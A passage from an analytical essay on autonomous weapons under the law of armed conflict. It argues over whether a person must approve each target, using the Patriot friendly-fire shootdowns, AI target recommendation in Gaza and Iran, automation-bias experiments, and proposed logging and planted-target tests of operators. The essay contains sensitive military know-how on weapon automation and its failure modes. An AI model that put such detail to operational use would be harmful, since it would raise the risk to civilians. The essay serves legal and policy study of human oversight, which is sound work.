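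Sari's argument about the text is stronger, but the ICRC can reply that checking everything in an area is one way to check whatever the weapon will hit there. Sari points out that in the *Dragomir Milošević* case the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to judge attacks by the character of the zone where they fell. That case concerned besieged Sarajevo, though, where civilians lived throughout the city. Inferring a target's character from its zone is much safer in a stretch of sea that holds only warships.

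For weapons that cannot understand context, the two views have much the same practical result. On the ICRC's view, the commander has to settle the context at activation. On Sari's view, some questions about context remain open after activation, including whether the civilian harm would be excessive. An army can then hand the decision back to a person, let the weapon decide, or program the weapon to break off when it detects a risk to civilians. A weapon that cannot understand context cannot be trusted to decide. Breaking off helps only with risks the sensors can detect, so the weapon might break off its attack on a tank with people standing beside it but still hit one parked against an occupied house. That leaves the army with having a person approve each target, or using the weapon only in surroundings so restricted that there is little to judge.

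### The law binds people, not weapons

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) makes the most direct case against the restriction in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. He points out that IHL "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment". Rifles and grenades cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody thinks they must. The people using them have to make that distinction, and so do people who use autonomous weapons.

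This is correct, and it refutes the claim that a weapon must understand context to be lawful. But the restriction governs how the weapon is used. If the whole duty falls on the commander, the commander needs a way to carry it out. Usually someone looks at the target, or at good information about it, and then decides. An autonomous weapon removes that step, so the commander needs a substitute.

Wood also argues that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot strafing a trench cannot see who is wounded as well as an infantryman in the trench can, and is not legally required to. By the same reasoning, someone who launches an autonomous weapon with poor sensors would have less of a duty to recognise the wounded. But this reasoning only works if the commander could not have got better information, for example through a video link, because the duty of precautions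 also covers the choice of weapon.

Wood stresses that Article 41 protects people who surrender only if they "clearly" express an intention to do so, so attackers need not infer unexpressed intentions. Wood says machines can reliably recognise raised hands and dropped weapons, and that some existing platforms already do. This may be true at close range, but in the wide aerial picture described earlier, a raised arm is one pixel.

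### Shells and bombs understand nothing either

An artillery shell cannot detect that a soldier has surrendered, but armies lawfully fire shells every day. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) similarly note that artillery and long-range missiles, like autonomous weapons, can malfunction or fall into the wrong hands. They add that lawyers ask whether a particular use was lawful instead of treating the weapon itself as unlawful.

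Gunners choose where a shell should land, so someone can examine the area around that point before they fire. The user of the munition over the valley instead chooses a description of the target, and the munition may strike anything in the search area that matches it. If the description also fits a farm vehicle, the munition can hit a farmer two kilometres from the nearest tank even if it flies perfectly.

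Wood anticipates this reply with an example. An enemy command centre in a city holds mostly soldiers, but usually also five to ten civilians, and it is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, and an autonomous quadcopter with a gun, which recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The quadcopter would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the quadcopter must be too, and that the attacker would have to choose the quadcopter.

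One can object that the quadcopter singles out the cleaner with the mop and shoots at them, while the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre with the same intention, and that no one can identify a moment when someone using the quadcopter breaks the law. But the quadcopter attacks people one at a time rather than the building, so if Sari is right that attackers must verify each specific target, they must verify the cleaner.

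Even so, the example is a serious problem for an absolute rule, because it would be perverse to forbid the quadcopter and leave the army free to drop the bomb. But the example includes only two weapons. The obvious third option is the same quadcopter with an operator who watches its camera and can recognise a mop. If a radio link can reach inside the building, Wood's own argument about minimising harm is a reason to use the operator. The autonomous quadcopter remains the least harmful choice only if the link cannot reach, and in that case supporters of the restriction have to admit that their rule could lead to more deaths.

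### Commanders can choose the place and time

Some of the weapon's opponents concede that a commander can supply the judgement it lacks. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for the control of military robots, accepts that the rule of distinction cannot demand perfect machines, since people are not perfect either. It also suggests that a commander might meet the rule by directing the weapon only against military objectives. If a commander sends the weapon against warships in an otherwise empty sea, the choice of location removes most of the need for the weapon to understand context.

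This objection is right that people can judge some context in advance, but choosing a place settles only the facts that stay fixed there. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Choosing the right field may keep civilians out of danger, but a soldier there can still be wounded or try to surrender. The ICRC warns that attacking people with weapons that cannot recognise surrender, especially in swarms, may violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

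Opponents and supporters also disagree about how empty the area must be. Wood thinks an anti-tank weapon that might mistake civilian construction vehicles for tanks could lawfully be used near them if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC's test for indiscriminate attacks, described earlier, would rule this out. Wood treats the mistaken strikes as incidental harm to weigh against the military gain, while the ICRC treats them as a failure to aim at a military objective. The ICRC's reading is safer, because a commander who expects the weapon to select construction vehicles cannot easily call those strikes accidental.

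### Humans also make mistakes

Anderson and colleagues argue that soldiers often fire out of panic or a desire for revenge, and that much of the law of war exists to restrain such emotions. Machines might be more accurate and more controlled. They would also shorten the time between identifying a target and striking it, leaving less time for civilians to wander in. Anderson and colleagues also cite NATO's crewed aircraft over Libya in 2011, which were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit mobile vehicles among civilians in a city.

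These are good reasons to use machines, but weaker reasons to leave out the person. NATO responded in Libya by asking for American Predator drones, which people fly by remote control. An operator far from the fighting is not in danger and has less cause to panic. A semi-autonomous munition can also be as accurate in its final dive as an autonomous one.

If the operator can only reject targets the algorithm has flagged, requiring approval cannot lead to more wrong strikes than the algorithm would make alone. In the earlier example, the algorithm flagged 19.8 military and 9.8 civilian vehicles in every 1,000, so 33% of its strikes would be wrong. Suppose an operator rejects 80% of the civilian vehicles and mistakenly rejects 5% of the military ones. About 18.8 military and 2 civilian vehicles remain, and the share of wrong strikes falls to about 9%. If the operator approves everything, it stays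 at 33%. Even 9% is far too high for a real valley, so approval does not make a poor algorithm acceptable.

The calculation would change if the army used the operator as an excuse to lower the algorithm's threshold, if the delay let civilians move into danger unseen, or if the machine became so much better than people that operators' rejections mostly spared enemy tanks. People make mistakes, but they can still catch some of a machine's errors. Ray Ramos, who fought with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, both admits error and argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026).

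### Jamming and saturation

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the main military objections to keeping a person in charge of each strike. Doing so takes many people, at least 55 for one Predator by an estimate they cite. An enemy can jam the communications link or attack it through computer networks. Combat may also become too fast for people to follow, so that a force relying on human approval always reacts too late. Schmitt and Thurnher expected these pressures to push the United States towards autonomy. They also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got beyond the design stage. Their operational objections have held up better than that argument, which the attack near Bakhmut has made out of date.

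Jamming hampers semi-autonomous weapons less than it may seem, because a munition that loses its link can still finish attacking a target an operator has already selected. But it can't take on new targets, and supporters of the restriction should acknowledge that this is a real loss for an army facing heavy jamming.

Lawyers could add that approval is not feasible when the link is down, so Article 57 does not require it. Sari reads the duty this way, but only if the weapon itself can verify targets well enough to overcome legal doubt and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. If neither the weapon nor a person can verify the target, the attacker has to hold fire, even when the link is jammed.

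In a saturation attack, the enemy fires so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with them individually. If twenty missiles, each flying 300 metres a second, appear 25 kilometres from a ship, they arrive in about 83 seconds. An operator approving targets one by one has roughly four seconds for each, and less after allowing for the time the ship's guns need. Because the targets are missiles, requiring approval for each one would protect hardly anyone, and the delay could lead to the ship being sunk.

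By contrast, an attacker who launches fifty munitions with one operator chose that number, and can launch fewer or assign more operators. The need for speed justifies dropping human approval when the enemy sets the pace and the targets need little judgement, but it is a weak justification when the attacker caused the shortage of time.

### Four possible policies

States could rely on existing law alone. Wood favours this, as do Schmitt and Thurnher, who call a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They accept that existing law forbids some conceivable autonomous weapons and would severely limit others. Anderson and colleagues also want to keep the existing framework, but would adapt it through a three-tiered process covering the development, deployment and use of these weapons.

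A second policy is to require approval by default and allow exceptions. No state or organisation appears to have explicitly proposed restricting weapons that cannot understand context to semi-autonomous use, though Article 36 has come close. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with arguing that the law requires human control over individual attacks. Sari records that the organisation's director, Richard Moyes, argued in 2016 that a machine cannot lawfully attack a military objective unless a human applies legal judgement to an attack on "that specific military objective at that time". According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, want weapons designed to require human input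 at specific steps of targeting, which could include approving the target but need not.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that attack people, as well as any whose effects users cannot understand or predict. It would restrict the rest to attacking military objectives by nature in places without civilians, with limits on area, time and scale and with effective supervision. Its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems in December 2026. Article 36, the organisation that did most to promote control over individual attacks, proposes a similar structure in *Target profiles* (2020), so it does not demand approval of every target.

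Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for going further and banning autonomous weapons in general, because telling soldiers from civilians requires judging intentions from cues such as tone of voice and body language. It considered it "not credible to assume a solution will be found", which looks less certain now that some models can infer a good deal from a picture. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow semi-autonomous ones, so its supporters have in effect proposed the restriction with no exceptions. The main difference is that a ban applies to the weapon itself, while a restriction on use would let an army keep a munition with several settings but forbid it to use some of them.

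The table shows what each policy would mean for four targets. "Approval" means that a person must approve the particular target.

| Target | Existing law only | Approval by default, with exceptions | No autonomous attacks on people, limits on the rest | General ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flying at a warship | The crew may let the guns fire automatically | A strong candidate for an exception | Automatic fire allowed under supervision | Approval, unless the ban spares supervised defences |
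| Tank in an empty desert | The commander may release the weapon after judging the risks | Approval, unless someone has justified an exception beforehand | Allowed within limits on area, time and number of strikes | Approval |
| Truck in a town | Rarely lawful without approval, but the commander decides | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Infantryman | The commander may release the weapon if it can tell who is a lawful target well enough for that place | Approval | Approval | Approval |

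The policies differ less on the missile than you would expect from their names. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that Human Rights Watch had not proposed banning human-supervised defences such as the Patriot system. Few people on any side would defend sending an autonomous weapon to hunt trucks in a town.

They disagree sharply about infantrymen. Wood thinks a machine can recognise an enemy uniform, and that in a war between regular armies this settles most of the question. But a uniform does not show whether its wearer is wounded or surrendering, and either can happen within seconds of the weapon's activation. Choosing a place without civilians does not solve this problem. Requiring a human to approve every target is the better rule here, even though it may sometimes have serious drawbacks in cases like Wood's command centre.

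The tank is a harder case. If the desert is empty and the search is short, a commander may rule out nearly everything that could make a strike unlawful, except a crew that surrenders or abandons the tank. Under existing law, the commander would decide on the day whether the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps within minutes and without test results. The ICRC's policy would allow the strike as long as it stayed within fixed limits. If approval were the default, someone would have to show beforehand, with evidence about this weapon in this kind of desert, that having a person check each tank would add too little to be worth requiring.

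That burden of proof is the main advantage of approval by default. Article 57, as Sari reads it, already requires people to verify targets where they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. If the weapon cannot understand context, people will be able to do this for most targets on land, so the default would mostly turn an existing duty into a rule that soldiers can follow without working it out each time. However, an army will sometimes let a lawful target go because the link was down and nobody had justified an exception. Opponents are right to count this as a drawback, and its size depends on how well approval works and how carefully armies choose the exceptions.

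## Making human approval a real check

Requiring a human to approve each target reduces wrong strikes only if the human catches some of the algorithm's mistakes. An operator who approves every target without checking still complies with the rule. An army that restricts a weapon to semi-autonomous use therefore has to decide what counts as approval and find out whether its operators are checking.

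### What the approver needs

When the munition finds a match, the operator needs to see the vehicle and much of its surroundings, including any clinic next door. Live video is better than a still image because a still cannot show that the crew is climbing out.

The operator also needs information that the algorithm did not use, such as a list of schools and hospitals updated this week, a view from another angle, or a report from troops who passed the vehicle an hour ago.

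Using this information takes time. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armies may need to design and run autonomous systems at human speed, and that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Defina adds that users must understand the weapon and the place where they use it. For the munition over the valley, that means training operators on the mistakes its software tends to make there, such as mistaking certain local tractors for troop carriers.

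A junior operator must also be free to refuse a target without asking permission, and without being penalized if it turns out to have been a legitimate target, such as a tank. An army that counts strikes but not correct refusals will discourage operators from refusing.

Finally, the weapon must hold fire if the operator does nothing, so that a distracted or undecided operator loses a target instead of killing someone by mistake.

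Other limits are still needed even when human approval works well. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute, calls for combining human supervision, limits on the weapon and control of the surroundings. In their view, the legal aim is for the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects.

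### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss something because the machine gave no alert.

The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Among the people least familiar with AI, about 19% changed their answers after AI advice. This share peaked at 29% among people with more familiarity and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident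 in it.

But the curve shows who defers to AI more clearly than it shows who defers wrongly, because some of the advice was right and changing an answer to match it was not a mistake. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to defer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

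Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The result is encouraging for trained operators, but an army should not assume its own operators would do as well. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator who approves a munition's match usually sees the algorithm's answer first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The cadets also did only ten rounds in a short survey, without danger, fatigue or a long run of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has just seen the algorithm correctly identify two hundred tanks in a row may therefore be less alert than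 the cadets were.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They were already ahead in practice, scoring 77% against the public's 52%. The model adjusts for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. The experiment could not test whether people overlook what a machine has failed to flag. That error may matter more for target approval, because it includes failing to notice a child whom the software never marked.

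Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. If operators did that, an army would lose almost half its targets. But the figure is probably much too high. The cadets' 516 trials almost equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, although the paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer.

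Distrusting a machine can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it. An operator should therefore find it easy to reject a military label such as "tank" and hard to override a protected one such as "ambulance".

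The experiments also suggest changing the operator's screen so that it first shows the scene without a label or score, and reveals the algorithm's answer only after the operator has recorded what is there. This takes a few more seconds, but it lets operators judge independently first, as the cadets did. Armies should also be careful how they describe the algorithm's testing to operators. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, so an exaggerated test record could make operators check less.

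### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American air defence system Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The jet did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the airmen. The Patriot crew had about a minute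 to decide, and fired.

A minute for a single target is more than many approvers would get, but the crew had little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. If so, following the procedures was not enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

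Commanders then tried to add a second check by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. John Hawley, an army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the result in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at a battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

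More people would not necessarily have helped. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Adding people provides much less protection when they all rely on the same faulty track.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate could result in Patriot shooting down friendly aircraft. The Board found that largely automatic procedures, and training operators to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control.

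Ding (2024) examines decisions that contractors and officials made about the software long before the war, often with little input from the soldiers who would use it. These decisions affect approval because an operator cannot use a wider view or a second source of information that the designers left out.

Hawley thinks that defence against a mass missile attack requires automation, but that people are very bad at watching a machine and stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Semi-autonomous use avoids part of this problem because the operator has to act before the weapon fires, but a crew can still trust the machine too much. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, yet similar incidents still occurred in tests when events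 departed from the script.

### Ninety proposals an hour

Suppose the software on several munitions proposes 90 vehicles an hour as targets to one operator. The operator has at most 40 seconds to look at each vehicle, search the surroundings for people, compare the location with a list of protected sites and make a decision.

In practice the operator would have less time. A ten-minute break every hour cuts the average to 33 seconds, and one doubtful truck that takes four minutes uses up the time for six targets. Proposals also come in clusters. If they arrive at random and each check takes *s* seconds, the average wait before the operator opens a picture is *ρs* / [2(1 − *ρ*)], where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time spent checking. With 30-second checks the wait averages 45 seconds. With 38-second checks it averages six minutes, and a truck may have left by then.

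An overloaded operator can look less carefully, approve several targets at once or let some proposals lapse. Letting proposals lapse is the only safe choice, but also the one most likely to annoy a commander. Approving several at once is acceptable only if the operator has examined each object. An operator can do that with five tanks in one column on one screen, but not by clicking "approve all" on a list of twelve places.

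The solution is to limit how many proposals reach each person. If a proper check takes two minutes and operators should spend no more than three-quarters of their time checking, each can handle about 22 proposals an hour. Ninety proposals an hour would therefore require four operators. An army with only one operator can launch fewer munitions or raise the algorithm's threshold for proposing a target.

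Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to this approach. They argue that the usual idea of human control assumes a form of micro-management, which becomes more limiting as robots gain autonomy. They would rather have commanders state their intent and the limits, as many Western armies do with trusted subordinates. That is a reasonable way to run a force with many machines, but it works with human subordinates because they understand the purpose of the mission and can adapt when circumstances change. A munition that cannot recognise a surrender lacks that understanding, so somebody else has to provide it.

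### Between approval and impact

Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time the munition arrives. If the munition is 1.5 kilometres from the tank and dives at 50 metres a second, it takes 30 seconds to arrive, and a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in that time. If the munition first has to cross the valley, the delay may be several minutes. An approval should therefore expire after a set period, which could be much shorter beside a road than in an empty desert. The operator should keep watching and be able to stop the dive for as long as the link lasts.

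The munition may also switch to a different object. For example, a tank drives behind a barn, the tracker loses it, and the munition locks onto a farm truck that comes out on the other side. The F-18 case was more extreme because the object the system originally targeted had never existed. If the tracker loses the approved vehicle, the approval should lapse, and the munition should break off and request approval again. Software will not always detect that it has switched, so the army also needs to know how often that happens.

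If the link fails after approval, the munition should finish the attack only if it has tracked the same object without a break. Before approving, the operator has to consider that the link could fail and leave nobody able to call off the attack. The choice of exceptions to the restriction determines whether jamming can ever justify a strike without approval.

### AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

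The wars in Gaza and Iran provide evidence about how people check targets under pressure, though not about autonomous weapons. In both wars, software recommended targets and people were supposed to review them before a strike. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, which is highly critical of the Israeli army, makes clear that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

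Much of what has been reported about human checks on AI targeting in Gaza is disputed. Israeli forces used AI tools to process intelligence for targeting, but the military describes them as intelligence management tools, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. The most serious allegations come from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their accounts, a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said they knew it was only 90% accurate, yet spent just seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify these claims. One officer said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human", according to Common Dreams.

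The Israeli military replied that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate, according to The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*. That reply describes the military's rules, so it does not disprove the officers' accounts of what they did. An Israeli intelligence source had earlier told another outlet that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

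If the officers' figures are right, one person could have cleared all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Listening for a male voice would reveal that a suspect had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main problem lay with the commanders who set the threshold, and longer checks alone would not have solved it. According to NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders also did not show whether intelligence came from human analysts or machines. Without that information, leaders cannot tell which reports need an extra check.

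RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that a hurried review would probably reflect automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that tools that recommend targets could be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined every recommendation.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. They used Maven, an American software platform that combines intelligence and suggests targets. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people may have worked in parallel and started before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators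 had very little time for review. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September.

The clearest known failure is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths. As of late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so the only account of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's account of the findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. For years, satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some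 analysts had noticed, but nobody had corrected the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision, but there is no public record of who approved the strike, how long they had or what they saw.

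If the officials' account is accurate, more review time alone would not have saved the school. An approver could have spent an hour comparing Maven's recommendation with the official database and found that they agreed. A recent picture of the playground would have been far more useful. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using a second AI system to check the first can help, but only if the second uses different and more recent information.

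### Measuring whether operators check

An army can check whether approval is working, because the weapon's control software can log what the operator saw, did and decided. Each of the main failures leaves signs in those records.

| Failure | How it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Operators approve false targets that testers have planted | Record the operator's own judgement before showing the algorithm's |
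| Overload | Decisions get faster as the queue gets longer | Limit the proposals each operator receives |
| Approval in batches | Many approvals within the same second | Require a separate look at each object |
| Stale approval | A long gap before impact, or new people in the last frames | Make approvals expire |
| Switch to another object | A break in the track, or an impact away from the approved vehicle | End the approval when the track breaks |
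| Loss of the link | A strike with no recorded approval | Hold fire, unless the operator had already approved this object |

Approval rates are the easiest measure. In the earlier valley example, the operator who rejected 80% of the civilian vehicles and 5% of the military ones would approve about 70% of the algorithm's proposals. An operator who approves 98% there can have rejected at most about 6% of the civilian vehicles. The same 98% might be reasonable at sea, where nearly every match is a warship, so reviewers need an estimate of how many proposals are likely to be wrong. An operator who rejects 30% at random would also have a normal-looking approval rate, but the share of errors among the approved proposals would stay the same.

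Decision times help to show when operators are approving attacks without checking them. If an operator needs at least 15 seconds to check the area around a vehicle, a typical time of four seconds shows that the check is not happening. It is also a bad sign if operators decide as quickly when the vehicle is on a crowded street as when it is in an empty field. But a slow operator may just be tired, so the software should also record whether the operator opened the wider view and consulted the other information.

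The most direct test is to plant false targets. Testers insert scenes that no one should approve, such as a crew with raised hands or an ambulance that the software has labelled as a troop carrier, and count how many the operator approves. Planted targets also give operators a reason to keep looking when the algorithm is usually right.

The results take time to collect. If one proposal in twenty is a plant, an operator who receives 90 an hour sees 50 plants in about eleven hours. If the operator approves 10 of them, the estimated error rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If the operator approves none, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Reviewers should combine results over weeks to get a more precise estimate. They should also include some genuine targets to find out how many the operator wrongly refuses.

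Planting false targets during combat is riskier than during training because it takes up operators' time and approving a fake scene could release a real weapon. After the F-18 case, it would be unwise to rely on an officer remembering which mode the system is in, so the software should make it impossible for approval of a planted scene to send a firing command. Most of this testing can take place in exercises, as long as their pace and length resemble those of real operations.

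None of these measures shows what happened on the ground. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. People who did not approve the strikes should review a sample of them, using information the operators did not have. Otherwise an error like the one in the Minab database could go undetected even if the operator passed every test of attention.

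### Whether a weak check is worse than none

Some would say a weak human check is worse than none because it hides who is responsible. Engineers may accept a less accurate algorithm because they expect an operator to catch its mistakes. Commanders may launch more munitions because someone has to approve each strike. When a strike goes wrong, the blame falls on an operator who had only forty seconds and a blurred picture to make the decision.

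The Patriot cases lend this some support. After the F-18 shootdown, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training. Hawley also recalls officials insisting that the system was under "positive human control" when that meant little more than someone sitting at the console.

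Removing the operator might make the commander's responsibility clearer, but it would not fix the algorithm or the database, and it would remove the last chance to notice the ambulance. An operator who catches only a fifth of the civilian vehicles still prevents some deaths, as long as the army does not relax other precautions. The logs can also make responsibility easier to trace if they record who set the threshold, who decided how many proposals each operator would receive and who understaffed the position. Whether any of these people committed a crime is a separate legal question.

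The objection is correct for armies that treat human approval as a formality. If a test plants ambulances among the proposed targets and operators approve them as readily as tanks, the operators are not selecting targets in any useful sense. Hawley says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and the rules should treat it as one. The army would then have to fix the approval process, justify an exception for the weapon or stop using it.

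## Deciding which uses could be exceptions

An army that wants a weapon to strike without approval should have to show that a commander can settle the legal questions when activating it, and that having a person check each target would be impossible, not just expensive. Five tests check for this, and a use has to pass all of them to be an exception. If it fails any of them, the army can still strike the target, but only with a person's approval.

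### The tests

The target must be a military objective by nature. A sensor can recognise a missile or a warship by its shape, speed or signal, but it cannot detect an intention to use a hotel as a headquarters.

The target's status must also stay the same until the strike, so an exception depends partly on how long the weapon will search compared with how quickly that status could change. A shell in flight stays hostile for the few seconds until it lands, but a radar site could change hands in an afternoon. A munition that searches for radar sites for ten minutes is therefore easier to justify than one that searches all day.

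Civilians must be absent from the area, or the force using the weapon must be able to keep them out. A more precise target profile would prevent some mistaken strikes on tractors and buses, but it would not protect people standing beside a real tank. The ICRC notes that some forces put up barriers around the area in which a weapon is active. An evacuation order is much weaker evidence that civilians are absent, because old and sick people often stay behind.

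A use can be an exception only if the time available or the conditions make human approval impossible. One way to check is to ask whether approval would still be impossible if the army had assigned more operators, bought better radios or launched fewer weapons. If approval would then be possible, the army is short of staff or equipment, and civilians should not be put at risk because of that shortage.

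Finally, a use can be an exception only if no less autonomous means could do the job. This follows from the duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm. The duty also applies when an army chooses between autonomous weapons, and the ICRC argues that it may require choosing one that a user can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop. An army with an exception should therefore still have someone supervise the weapon whenever possible.

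These tests are stricter than existing law, which permits some civilian harm if it is proportionate. Under the stricter tests, the commander does not have to judge proportionality for a scene that does not exist yet, because there is no civilian harm to weigh where there are no civilians.

### How the main candidates fare

The entries describe the usual case, and a particular operation could come out differently.

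| Target | By nature | Status stable | Civilians absent | Approval impossible | Less autonomous means fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and shells in flight | Yes | Yes | Usually, at sea | If many arrive or warning is short | Yes | Exception |
| Rockets fired at a vehicle | Yes | Yes | Not in a busy street | Yes | Yes | Exception away from crowds |
| Radars | Yes | For a short search | Depends on the site | Sometimes | Sometimes | Case by case |
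| Warships | Yes | Mostly | Depends on traffic | Rarely | Rarely | Approval |
| Submerged submarines | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often | Sometimes | Case by case |
| Armoured vehicles on an emptied battlefield | Yes | Unless the crew gives up | Hard to prove | Under jamming | Rarely | Approval, with rare exceptions |
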